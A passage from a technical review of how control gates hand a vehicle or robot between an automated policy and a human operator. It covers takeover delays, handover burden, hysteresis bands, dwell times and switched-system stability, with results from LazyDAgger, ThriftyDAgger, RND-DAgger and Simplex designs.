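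The 40-second figure comes from easy motorway driving, where nobody had to hurry. People can do some useful things sooner. Drivers in Wang and Zhou's study often resolved a conflict within a few seconds, although braking to avoid the car ahead is a much narrower task than steering smoothly for a minute.

### Pilots under short cycles of automation

The most direct experiment on rapid switching found that pilots tracked a target best when control changed most often. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested six qualified pilots in a fixed simulator. They used a stick to keep a moving cursor on a target while managing fuel and watching for warning lights and gauge errors. The tracking task alternated between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each pilot flew all three cycles at three levels of difficulty,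 for five minutes each.

Tracking error was significantly lower with 15-second periods than with 60-second ones. But the pilots reported more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycle, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers conclude in the paper's abstract that excessively short cycles disrupt performance, but they acknowledge in the discussion that the tracking results went against their expectations.

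Cycle length made no difference to the pilots' tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. Error built up later, as they went on tracking by hand. The short cycle probably helped because it gave them frequent breaks, not because switching itself was good for them.

Taking over may have hurt performance on the other tasks. In those first 15 seconds, pilots managed the fuel somewhat worse when the tracking was harder, although this result was also borderline. Most of the five pilots who completed the debriefing questionnaire said automation reduced their workload, but they found the changes moderately distracting. Three said they couldn't track at their best immediately after taking over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) later called this kind of cycling "a problematic long-term strategy" because of its handover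 costs.

The experiment is reassuring about 15-second periods in a simple task, but it is much weaker evidence about chatter. The pilots got control twice a minute, compared with about 34 times a minute in the earlier example of the sinking aircraft. The changes came mostly at fixed intervals, with a clear change in the display. Pilots could see what the tracking task required by looking at the cursor, so they had little to work out after each handover. With only six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate adverse effect.

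Scallen and colleagues also describe how the operator's workload could cause chatter. Suppose a machine takes over a task when the pilot is overloaded and returns it when the pilot has recovered. Retaking control is work, so it could overload the pilot again and trigger another takeover. To prevent this, they propose a minimum time between changes of control.

### Counting the burden

A simple formula adds up the operator's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on a person who supervises a learning robot as

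B = L·C + D

Here C is the number of handovers in either direction, L is the time each one takes, and D is the time the person spends in control. L and D are measured in steps, where one step is the time needed for one action.

If the supervisor takes control ten times for two actions each, there are 20 handovers and 20 actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. If they take control twice for ten actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. The person does the same amount of controlling in both cases, but handovers add five times as much burden in the first.

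The difference is large when steps are short. At 20 steps a second, 20 actions take one second. If each handover takes three seconds, L is 60. The ten short interventions take 1,220 steps, or 61 seconds of the supervisor's time, while the two longer ones take 13 seconds.

Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while it waits for the person. This is reasonable for a robot arm folding cloth, but not for an aircraft, which keeps moving during every handover. In flight, L therefore measures both a demand on the pilot's time and a period in which the aircraft's situation may be getting worse.

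The formula also uses the same L for every handover, so ten handovers in twenty seconds count the same as ten over an hour if the person spends the same total time in control. But L is probably smaller for a pilot who gave up control two seconds ago than for one who has been reading a chart for ten minutes. The formula may therefore overstate the burden of each rapid handover, even though rapid handovers together can burden and confuse the operator much more.

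### Does switching change how the operator performs?

Many switching algorithms treat the operator as a fixed rule, π(s), that gives the same response to a situation s no matter when the operator took over. Hoque and colleagues model their supervisor this way. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues do too, but add that their results could extend, under some smoothness assumptions, to people whose behaviour changes because of switching.

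The driving evidence counts against a fixed rule. Merat and colleagues' drivers steered differently at 5, 15 and 40 seconds after a handover, although the road was much the same. A more realistic model would be π(s, k), where k is the time since the operator received control. Scallen and colleagues' results fit a fixed rule better, at least for tracking, because cycle length didn't affect performance just after a takeover. However, they compared the three cycle lengths with one another and not with pilots who flew by hand throughout, so the comparison wouldn't show a drop in performance common to all three.

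A simulation by Straitouri and colleagues shows what can go wrong if the assumption is false. They programmed a simulated driver to overlook other cars for one step after each switch. The machine couldn't recognise stones on the road. In one run, a system whose driving policy stayed fixed after its initial training gave the driver control to avoid a stone. The driver immediately moved into the space of another car, which carried a higher penalty than hitting the stone. A system that kept training its driving policy while the driver and machine took turns left the machine in control at that point.

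In two other scenarios, where switching didn't affect the driver, both systems performed about equally well. The researchers chose the driver's lapse, so the simulation doesn't measure how often real drivers have one. It does show that even a very brief lapse can reverse the right decision, because it comes exactly when the gate depends on the person.

Adding k to the model makes it harder to train, because the designer needs examples of how people respond to each situation one second after a handover, ten seconds after, and so on. Recordings of someone driving or flying alone contain almost none of these.

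### The shortest useful period of control

The sinking aircraft from the earlier example gives a way to estimate how long a pilot must keep control to do any good. The faulty policy loses 0.4 metres a second relative to the approach path, and the pilot can regain 0.6 metres a second. If the pilot's recovery begins d seconds after the handover, the aircraft has by then lost a further 0.4d metres. Regaining them takes 0.4d/0.6 seconds. The pilot therefore needs control for

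d × (1 + 0.4/0.6) ≈ 1.67d seconds

just to return the aircraft to the height at which they received it. The table uses the FAA's test allowances for pilots and the delay that Merat and colleagues found in drivers.

| Situation | Delay before recovery | Further height lost | Time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on approach | 2 s | 0.8 m | 3.3 s |
| Pilot in climb, cruise or descent | 4 s | 1.6 m | 6.7 s |
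| Driver in the Leeds simulator | 10 s | 4.0 m | 16.7 s |

If the gate takes control back before the break-even time, the aircraft is lower than it was when the pilot took over. The break-even time depends on how fast the situation worsens and how fast the operator can correct it, but with any delay before an effective response, a handover that ends too early leaves the situation worse.

For a lasting problem, giving the pilot control for less than about three seconds is probably pointless, and even five seconds may be too short outside the approach phase. Fifteen seconds looks workable if the pilot has been watching and the task is simple, as in Scallen and colleagues' experiment. For an operator who has been doing something else, 40 seconds is a more sensible starting point. These are rough estimates from a few experiments, and a designer would need to test them with the actual aircraft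 and crew.

Some problems need only one quick action. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a collision may have done everything necessary in two seconds. Even then, the driver gains nothing if the machine takes back control immediately, so there is little reason for it to hurry.

### From driving to flying

Most of these times come from drivers, and it isn't clear whether pilots would be faster or slower. Pilots train for failures, and an airliner has a second pilot who can diagnose the problem while the first one flies. In cruise, pilots also usually have far more room than drivers. Drivers in the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, had seven seconds' warning of a collision ahead at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 194 metres.

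On the other hand, a driver can learn a lot from one look at the road, while a pilot in cloud has to build the same picture from instruments, some of which may be wrong, as they were on flight 447. A car on a straight road also usually stays in its lane for a moment if nobody steers, whereas both accident aircraft rolled rapidly as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

The order of the stages probably carries over from driving to flying better than their lengths do. Pilots and drivers can both react before they understand, and both need time to settle. But we can't assume that 40 seconds of steering corrections on a motorway means 40 seconds of corrections on an approach. The pilot may already be following every movement of the aircraft, or may have only a few seconds before reaching the ground.

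## Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

A common remedy for chatter is to give the gate two thresholds. The operator gets control when the score reaches the upper threshold, and the machine gets it back only when the score drops to the lower one. The gap between the thresholds is the hysteresis band. While the score is inside the band, control stays where it is.

### The rule step by step

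If a is the lower threshold and b the upper one, the gate gives control at step t to

- the operator, if zₜ ≥ b
- the policy, if zₜ ≤ a
- whoever had it at step t − 1, if zₜ lies between a and b.

The table covers twelve readings of a score, starting with the policy in control. One gate has a single threshold at 0.5, and the other has thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6.

| Reading | Score | Single threshold | Two thresholds |
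|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | 0.52 | Pilot | Policy |
| 3 | 0.48 | Policy | Policy |
| 4 | 0.55 | Pilot | Policy |
| 5 | 0.61 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 6 | 0.57 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 7 | 0.49 | Policy | Pilot |
| 8 | 0.53 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 9 | 0.44 | Policy | Pilot |
| 10 | 0.39 | Policy | Policy |
| 11 | 0.46 | Policy | Policy |
| 12 | 0.51 | Pilot | Policy |

Replacing the single threshold with the band reduces the number of handovers from seven to two, but it also brings the pilot in at the fifth reading instead of the second. If the score was rising because of a real problem, the policy could have made that problem worse during those three extra readings.

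A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 follows the same rule. A circuit called a Schmitt trigger uses this rule to turn a noisy voltage into a clean on-off signal. *Symmetry violation-driven hysteresis loops as measurands for noise-resilient sensors* (2025) calls the gap between the trigger's thresholds a "noise buffer", because only a large enough change in the voltage can cross it.

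### How much time a band buys

We can calculate exactly how long control stays with the person or the machine when the score is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, like the one in the earlier table, whose correlation with its past values decays exponentially over time. We assume that the gate monitors the score continuously. We measure the score from its average in units of its standard deviation, and put the thresholds at +h and −h. The reversion rate θ describes how strongly the score tends back towards its average, and is about 1.05 per second for the earlier score.

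After a handover at one threshold, the next can happen only at the other. The average time between handovers is therefore the average time the score takes to get from −h to +h for the first time. *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) calls this kind of calculation "a classical textbook problem". It also comes up in neuroscience. Kreutz-Delgado (2015), in *Mean Time-to-Fire for the Noisy LIF Neuron*, derives the average wait for a model nerve cell whose voltage fluctuates until it reaches a threshold, fires and resets. For the gate, the average wait is

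(√(2π)/θ) × the integral of Φ(u)·e^(u²/2) from −h to h

where Φ(u) is the fraction of time that the score spends below u. Since Φ(u) and Φ(−u) add up to 1, each level above the average combines with its mirror image below, which leaves

mean time between handovers = (√(2π)/θ) × the integral of e^(u²/2) from 0 to h

The factor e^(u²/2) is large at levels the score rarely reaches, so the outer parts of a wide band account for most of the wait.

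The table gives the results for θ = 1.05. The last column shows how much later the pilot gets control than with a single threshold at the average, if a real problem raises the score by half a standard deviation per second.

| h | Mean time between handovers | Handovers to the pilot per minute | Extra delay in a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 s | 24 | 1 s |
| 1 | 2.8 s | 11 | 2 s |
| 1.5 | 5.5 s | 5.4 | 3 s |
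| 2 | 11 s | 2.7 | 4 s |
| 3 | 84 s | 0.4 | 6 s |

Doubling h from 1 to 2 makes the time between handovers four times as long, and doubling it from 1.5 to 3 makes it fifteen times as long, while the extra delay only doubles each time. A wide band is therefore worth the extra delay when the score's fluctuations are pure noise. With no band, the formula gives zero time between handovers, which fits the earlier finding that reading this score more often keeps increasing the number of handovers. A gate that reads the score twenty times a second misses some brief touches of the threshold, so its handovers would be somewhat further apart than those in the table.

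By the earlier estimate, a pilot on approach needs control for about 3.3 seconds just to regain the height lost while taking over. A band with h = 1 gives the pilot 2.8 seconds on average, which is too short, while h = 1.5 gives 5.5 seconds. Many of the pilot's turns in control will be much shorter than these averages.

The formula also assumes the band is centred on the score's average. If the designer moves it up, to between 1 and 3 standard deviations above the average, the policy keeps control for about 80 seconds at a time. The pilot then has control for only about 0.8 seconds, because the score falls quickly from so high a level. This gate would rarely interrupt the pilot, but it would usually take control back before the pilot had started to fly.

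### Later help or longer turns

The band adds the most delay when a problem grows slowly. A sudden failure that pushes the score past both thresholds in one step brings the pilot in immediately, with or without a band.

In the earlier example, the aircraft sinks 0.4 metres a second under the policy, so raising the upper threshold from 10 to 12 metres below the path would bring the pilot in five seconds later. The designer can avoid this delay by leaving the upper threshold where the single one was and putting the whole band below it, but the operator then keeps control for longer.

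Suppose instead that the pilot still gets control at 10 metres, but the policy gets it back only at 7. After the same one-second delay, the pilot takes 5.7 seconds to climb from 10.4 metres to 7, and the policy takes 7.5 seconds to sink back to 10. The cycle lasts about 14 seconds, so the pilot gets control about four times a minute instead of 34.

That is a big improvement, and nearly seven seconds is long enough for the pilot to do some good. But a band only slows the cycle. The rule doesn't account for how often the policy has already failed, so the cycle continues for as long as the policy has its fault.

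### Predicted and measured disagreement

Most experiments with two-threshold gates come from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an operator's actions. The operator sometimes takes over to demonstrate what to do in situations the policy handles badly.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a single-threshold system that later researchers used for comparison. A neural network steered a simulated racing car from camera images. At every step, a second network predicted whether the first one's steering would differ too much from that of a reference driver, which was also a program. If so, the reference driver steered. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about 20% of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. With the initial version of the steering network, the reference driver drove 7% of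 the time on an empty road and 11% in traffic. The paper doesn't report the number of handovers.

In 2021, Hoque and colleagues found that SafeDAgger switched control often, and developed LazyDAgger to reduce this. Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger gives the operator control based on a prediction of how much the operator's action would differ from the policy's. While the operator is acting, the system can measure this difference and use it to decide when to take control back. If it relied on a prediction instead, wrongly predicting agreement could end the operator's turn too early. Before returning control to the policy, LazyDAgger can also require the measured difference to fall below a lower threshold than the one used to request help.

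The first tests of LazyDAgger used three simulated walking or running robots, with trained programs as the supervisors. The return threshold was a tenth of the request threshold for two of the robots and half of it for the third. LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer handovers than SafeDAgger, and its policies performed as well or better. LazyDAgger also added random noise to the supervisor's actions during training, to expose the policy to more situations, so the reduction didn't come from the thresholds alone.

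Fewer handovers didn't always mean less work for the person either. With one robot, LazyDAgger had a lower calculated burden however short each handover was. With the other two, its burden was lower only if each handover took longer than 4.3 actions for one robot and 7.6 for the other.

Hoque and colleagues then used a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle, and the supervisor took over by clicking and dragging on a picture of the cloth. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and didn't learn further during the trials. The table gives totals over ten trials with each method.

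| Measure | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Handovers | 53 | 21 |
| Operator actions | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 108 | 47 |

The supervisor did slightly more work under LazyDAgger, but in far fewer turns. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures came from reaching the limit of 15 actions, which Hoque and colleagues blame on supervisor turns that ended too soon. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the system didn't request help even though the policy's action was far from what the supervisor would have done, a problem that a better rule for returning control can't fix.

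If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as eight successes against two would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the trials are weaker evidence for a hysteresis band than they appear, because LazyDAgger's two thresholds had the same value in this experiment, according to the paper's appendix. Both methods requested help in the same way, so the improvement probably came from using measured disagreement to decide when to return control.

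Setting the thresholds was also laborious. Hoque and colleagues started with the 20% rule, raised the request threshold to reduce handovers, and then lowered the return threshold to lengthen the operator's turns. Each change meant running the experiment again and more work for the supervisor. If the request threshold was too high, the policy could perform worse because it didn't get help often enough.

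### Setting thresholds from a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) automates most of this tuning. The user chooses the fraction of steps at which the robot should request help, and the system computes the thresholds from the robot's own experience.

ThriftyDAgger uses two scores to decide when to request help. Novelty measures the variation in the actions chosen by several versions of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the policy will complete the task from the current state. With a budget of 1%, the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited score above it. The operator gets control if either score is above its threshold.

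The policy gets control back when its risk is below the median for the states it has visited and its measured disagreement with the operator is below the average for states in which the operator was acting. The hysteresis band for risk therefore runs from the 50th percentile to the 99th.

The budget is only approximate. In a simulated task where a robot arm threaded a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each is close to the 1% budget, but together they come to almost twice that.

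Ten people took part in a test of all three systems. Each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed help. The table shows averages per session.

| Measure | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takeovers | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Operator actions | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Robot tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
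| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger. This is the best evidence here that separate thresholds help people as well as programs. But the robots could wait for the operator, and ThriftyDAgger differed from the others in its scores as well as its thresholds, so the study can't show how much the gap between thresholds contributed.

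In a separate test with one robot, fewer takeovers may have lowered the success rate. With help available, the robot completed the ring task in 17 of 20 runs under SafeDAgger, 11 of 20 under LazyDAgger and all 20 under ThriftyDAgger. In successful runs, LazyDAgger requested help less than half as often as SafeDAgger. The gap in success between those two could be due to chance or to the separate training of their policies, but reducing takeovers doesn't help if the robot needed them.

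Thresholds can also go out of date as the policy learns. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that a policy with a fixed uncertainty threshold may keep requesting help with things it has already mastered. In one of their driving simulations, the uncertainty score stayed low when the car in front suddenly turned, but triggered a request on a bend that the policy could handle. Their system uses a learned estimate of whether the expert would step in to decide when to request help, and measured disagreement to decide when to return control. It recalculates the request threshold during training so that the estimate exceeds it in 5% of the states the policy has visited.

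In their main driving test, policies trained this way completed 82% of routes, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. However, the experts were programs, and the study didn't count handovers. Percentiles also have a weakness, because if the scores of all states fall together as the policy improves, the threshold falls with them and the gate keeps requesting help about as often as before.

### One novelty threshold in both directions

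LazyDAgger's return rule compares actions, which works best when the operator always does the same thing in the same situation, and people don't. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) therefore base the decisions to take and return control on how unfamiliar the state is. In their system, RND-DAgger, one neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output for states in the training data. The second network's error is larger for unfamiliar states, so it can be used to measure novelty.

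RND-DAgger uses the same novelty threshold for handing control to the expert and returning it to the machine. To prevent very short expert turns, it returns control only after novelty has stayed below the threshold for a set number of readings. The table compares how many times the experts, which were programs, took over under RND-DAgger and under a simplified version of LazyDAgger. The simplified version had a hysteresis band but measured disagreement at every step instead of predicting it.

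| Task | RND-DAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 368 | 3,437 |
| Simulated running robot | 708 | 312 |
| Maze game | 1,214 | 1,238 |

Neither approach was consistently better. Biré and colleagues suggest that LazyDAgger did well with the running robot because its expert acted consistently, which makes disagreement a reliable score. Much of RND-DAgger's stability came from the waiting rule. Without it, the expert took control of the running robot 1,985 times instead of 708. A good score with one threshold can cause fewer handovers than a poor score with two, so we can learn little about bands in general by comparing these systems.

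### Calibrating each direction separately

AutoIntervene (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) searches a different part of its memory of successful runs depending on who has control. Its scores therefore have a different spread in each case, and a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other.

To set the thresholds, Tang and Zhi held out six successful demonstrations of each task from training. They ran the gate on these recordings twice, once as if the policy had control and once as if the operator did, to get two sets of scores for visual match and for how unusual the proposed action was.

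While the policy has control, the gate rejects a proposed action if either score is among the worst 5% in the first set. While the operator has control, it accepts a proposal only if neither score is among the worst 30% in the second set. Control changes only after two consecutive readings agree. The return test is stricter than the request test, so the two act as a hysteresis band, even though the numbers on the two scales aren't directly comparable. Tang and Zhi repeat the calibration whenever the policy has learned from new data.

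They compared AutoIntervene with their own adaptations of LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger on a two-armed robot that had to open a box. In ten runs, they moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the policy would miss the lid, and in another ten they left it alone. A takeover counted as correct only if it came no later than three seconds after the failed grasp, and a return only if it came after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. They tested RND-DAgger with waits of 5 and 30 readings before each return.

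| Method | Correct takeovers, box moved | Correct returns after them | Undisturbed runs with a needless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger rule | 4 of 10 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, 5 readings | 8 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, 30 readings | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 10 |

RND-DAgger chattered because, after it returned control to the policy, novelty could rise past the same threshold again and return control to the operator. Tang and Zhi stopped each run after five such cycles. Only 16% of RND-DAgger's takeovers in the runs with the moved box were correct, which implies about 50 takeovers in ten runs, so it apparently reached the limit every time. A longer wait delayed each return but did not stop the cycle.

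The LazyDAgger rule had the opposite problem. It never returned control, because the operator's actions during the recovery stayed too different from what the policy proposed.

AutoIntervene's perfect result comes from a single stage of one task. Even ten undisturbed runs with no needless takeover are compatible with a true rate of needless takeovers of up to about 26%. The adapted systems followed the published rules for setting thresholds, but their original designers might have tuned them better for this robot than Tang and Zhi did.

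The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds either, because AutoIntervene also used different scores, and Tang and Zhi didn't test their own scores with one shared threshold. When they removed the check on the proposed action and left only the visual match, the gate still caught nine of the ten failures, but only five of its nine returns were correct. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal for returning control, whatever the thresholds.

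### Getting stuck on one side

A band between the two thresholds stops chatter by making control harder to transfer, but it can make transfer too hard. Suppose the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6, and light fog raises the score to a steady 0.5. The policy keeps control if it had control when the fog arrived, and otherwise the pilot does. Who flies in the same fog therefore depends on what happened earlier, perhaps a single gust. With a wider band, control depends on earlier events in more situations.

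If the policy keeps control during a moderate problem, nobody may notice until it is serious, whereas if the pilot keeps control unnecessarily, the aircraft is still flown competently but the automation is no longer useful. A designer who is unsure should probably risk leaving the pilot in control too long, by keeping the request threshold low enough to catch moderate problems and accepting longer operator turns.

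Combining remedies can make this worse. When Biré and colleagues added their waiting rule to the LazyDAgger band, the expert took over once in each episode with the simulated running robot and kept control until the episode ended. The policy also learned poorly.

Return rules based on disagreement are especially prone to this with human operators. Suppose the operator and the policy agree on average, but each of the operator's commands differs from the policy's by an independent random amount at every step, and control returns when the total squared difference is less than a tenth of its average. With one command, such as steering, this happens at about one step in four, so the operator's turn ends almost immediately. With 14 commands, as on Tang and Zhi's robot, it happens at about one step in 110,000, or once every hour and a half at twenty steps a second. Real operators vary more smoothly,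 but the example shows how the same rule can return control far too soon on one machine and practically never on another.

A designer can check for this before anyone uses the gate by recording skilled operators in ordinary conditions and finding how often their scores would allow control to return. AutoIntervene's calibration includes a version of this check. Each of its two scores passes the return test in 70% of readings from successful demonstrations, so both must pass together in at least 40%. By the same reasoning, the two tests together can falsely reject at most 10% of such readings while the policy has control. At five readings a second, that could still mean a rejection every two seconds, which is one reason the gate needs more than one rejection before it acts.

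### When the score depends on who has control

A handover often changes what the score measures, although the two-threshold rule treats it as the same quantity throughout. Disagreement can be measured only while the operator is acting, so it has to be estimated while the policy is acting. Novelty may be low only because the pilot is flying well, and may rise again soon after the policy takes over.

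This puts a lower limit on the useful width of a band. Suppose the score typically rises by J when the policy replaces the pilot, even though nothing else has changed. Control will come straight back to the pilot unless

b − a > J

For example, if control returns at a novelty of 0.4 and novelty then rises by 0.25, an upper threshold of 0.6 is too low even without noise. RND-DAgger used the same threshold for taking and returning control, so any rise that crossed it could start another cycle.

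A designer can estimate J by returning control to the policy many times in a simulator, in conditions it can handle, and recording how far the score rises in the next few seconds. If J is so large that the band would delay help in a real emergency, the designer should use a return score that estimates how well the policy would do if it took over now, rather than widen the band. ThriftyDAgger approximates this with a risk score that estimates the policy's chance of finishing the task, and AutoIntervene does something similar by checking the policy's proposed actions while the operator is still in control. Neither method can measure what the policy would actually do over the next ten seconds, so some returns will still be mistakes.

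## Dwell times, confirmation counts and cooldowns

A hysteresis band can't guarantee that either side keeps control for a minimum time, because a fast-moving score can cross both thresholds in quick succession. Timing rules make the gate wait. A dwell time sets how long each side must keep control, a confirmation count sets how many readings must agree before control moves, and a cooldown blocks new requests for a while after the last one.

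### What each rule delays

| Rule | When the wait starts | Handover it can delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time for the operator | When the operator gets control | Return to the policy |
| Dwell time for the policy | When the policy gets control | Help from the operator |
| Confirmation count for requests | At the first high reading | Help from the operator |
| Confirmation count for returns | At the first low reading | Return to the policy |
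| Cooldown | After a handover or a request | Help from the operator |

A dwell time has no effect if the score would have left control where it was anyway. A confirmation count delays every handover it applies to, including those that were right from the first reading, though a short count such as AutoIntervene's two readings adds little delay. A cooldown works much like a dwell time for the policy, but it can also start after the operator turns down a request.

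Suppose the pilot of the sinking aircraft must keep control for at least seven seconds, and the gate has a single threshold at 10 metres below the path. The aircraft sinks to 10.4 metres below the path while the pilot reacts, then climbs for six seconds to 6.8 metres. Under the policy, it then takes eight seconds to sink back to 10 metres. The pilot therefore gets control four times a minute instead of 34, about the same as with the band that returned control at 7 metres.

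Like the band, the dwell time only slows the cycle, but it also limits the number of handovers, however noisy the score is. If each of the pilot's turns lasts at least seven seconds, the gate can't give the pilot control more than about nine times a minute.

The dwell time's weakness is that it doesn't respond to what happens during the wait. If the policy has a dwell time of five seconds and runs into trouble after one, the pilot gets control four seconds late. In this example, the aircraft would sink another 1.6 metres in those four seconds.

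### How switching can destabilise two stable controllers

People's reaction times are one reason to make a gate wait. Another reason, from control theory, applies even if both controllers are programs that respond instantly. Two controllers can each be stable, meaning that either one alone would bring the system to rest, but switching between them can drive the system further and further from its resting point.

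Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov Functions and Other Analysis Tools for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives a standard example. The state is a point (x, y), and both controllers are trying to bring it to the origin. Controller A has the matrix [−1 10; −100 −1], which means

dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y

Controller B has the matrix [−1 100; −10 −1], which means

dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y

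Under either controller, the point spirals clockwise around the origin about five times a second, and the spiral shrinks by a factor of e every second. A's spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, and B's has the reverse proportions.

Suppose a gate uses A when x and y have opposite signs and B when they have the same sign. Starting on the horizontal axis, the point follows A's tall spiral down to the vertical axis. Without shrinkage, this quarter turn would leave it √10, or 3.16, times as far from the origin as it started. The turn takes about 0.05 seconds, during which the spiral shrinks by 5%, so the actual factor is 3.01. The gate then switches to B, whose wide spiral multiplies the distance by 3.01 again.

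| Time | Position | Next controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (1, 0) | A |
| 0.05 s | (0, −3.0) | B |
| 0.10 s | (−9.1, 0) | A |
| 0.15 s | (0, 27) | B |
| 0.20 s | (82, 0) | A |

After one second, the point is about four billion times as far away as at the start. If the gate swaps where it uses A and B, the distance shrinks by a factor of 3.3 every quarter turn, much faster than under either controller alone. Fast switching is therefore not always harmful, but a designer can't tell whether it will be just from knowing that both controllers are stable.

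*HG-DAgger*, a paper by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues on robots that learn from human drivers, raises the same danger and adds that people may make it worse. Pilots who notice they have lost some authority over an aircraft often respond more strongly, which can make them work against the control system. In HG-DAgger, the driver therefore takes over by turning the wheel and keeps control until they press a button to return it. This guarantees the driver an uninterrupted period of control without a timer, but they have to watch the car constantly to know when to step in.

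### How long a dwell time has to be

A long enough dwell time makes any pattern of switching between A and B stable. To find out how long, we can measure distance from the origin with a different function for each controller. For A, we use V_A = 10x² + y², which would stay constant around A's spiral if the spiral weren't steadily shrinking, so it falls in proportion to e^(−2t) while A has control. For B, we use V_B = x² + 10y², which falls at the same rate while B has control.

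At a switch, we have to change from one measure to the other, and the new value can be up to ten times the old one. To make up for this, the active controller must first reduce its own measure by more than a factor of ten. This takes

ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 seconds

This estimate is only slightly longer than necessary. If the gate switches every 1.142 seconds, or 23 quarter turns, the point can still move about 0.9% further away with each switch.

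Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show that the gate doesn't have to wait this long every time. Suppose each controller's measure falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and changing measures multiplies the value by at most μ. The system is stable if the number of switches in any period of length T is at most

N₀ + T/τₐ, where τₐ > ln(μ)/(2λ)

Here τₐ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. In Branicky's example, μ = 10 and λ = 1, so any average dwell time above 1.15 seconds is enough.

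A gate can enforce this limit with a store of permits. For example, it could start with two permits, use one for each handover and regain one every ten seconds, up to a maximum of two. It could then make two handovers in quick succession, for instance to catch a stumble and return control, but no more than eight in any minute. If the permits run out while the policy has control, the operator can't take over, so the gate should always keep one permit for the operator.

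The theorem assumes that both controllers are stable, but the policy in the sinking aircraft isn't. The aircraft keeps sinking while the policy has control, however long the policy's dwell time. The theorem also treats each controller as a fixed rule, while a pilot may fly differently just after a handover. A stability calculation therefore gives only a minimum dwell time, and people may need far longer to settle into steady control.

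### Dwell times in robots with a backup controller

In a Simplex design, a dwell time that applies only to the trusted backup can delay the return to the unproven controller without delaying the backup's takeover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a sidewalk delivery robot that works this way. The robot must stay within a metre of its planned path. A learned controller steers until the robot gets too close to the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. The backup then takes over at once and keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds.

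To choose this figure, Jäger and colleagues simulated the backup's recovery from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They measured how long the robot took to come within 10 centimetres of the path and stay there for 1.5 seconds. The longest time from any state in the recoverable region was 12.45 seconds, so every recovery lasts that long.

The table shows what happened on a simulated track with square corners.

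| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Both, with the dwell time | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |

The combined system kept within the limit, but it was hardly faster than the backup alone. The straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. At its top speed of half a metre a second, the backup covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, so it probably held control for most of the distance to the next corner. On a gently curving track, where the backup rarely had to take over from the learned controller, the dwell time barely reduced speed.

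The same group later dropped the fixed wait. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which the backup returns control as soon as the robot's position and heading errors are small enough. An optional margin makes the return test stricter, as a hysteresis band would. In the simplest simulations, recoveries took 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average and at most 4.45 seconds. In three outdoor runs with a learned controller, the backup stepped in about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds.

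The newer robot was faster and had different backup controllers, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of dropping the timer. But a return test based on the robot's state can shorten or lengthen the backup's time in control. On the tightest circle in the outdoor tests, where recovery was hardest, one configuration kept the backup in control for an average of 12.7 seconds.

### A stricter test for returning control

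*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that uses predictions to determine when an untrusted controller can control a drone. At intervals of Δ, a gate works out everywhere the drone could go in the next 2Δ, whatever the untrusted controller does. If the drone could hit something, a backup controller takes over.

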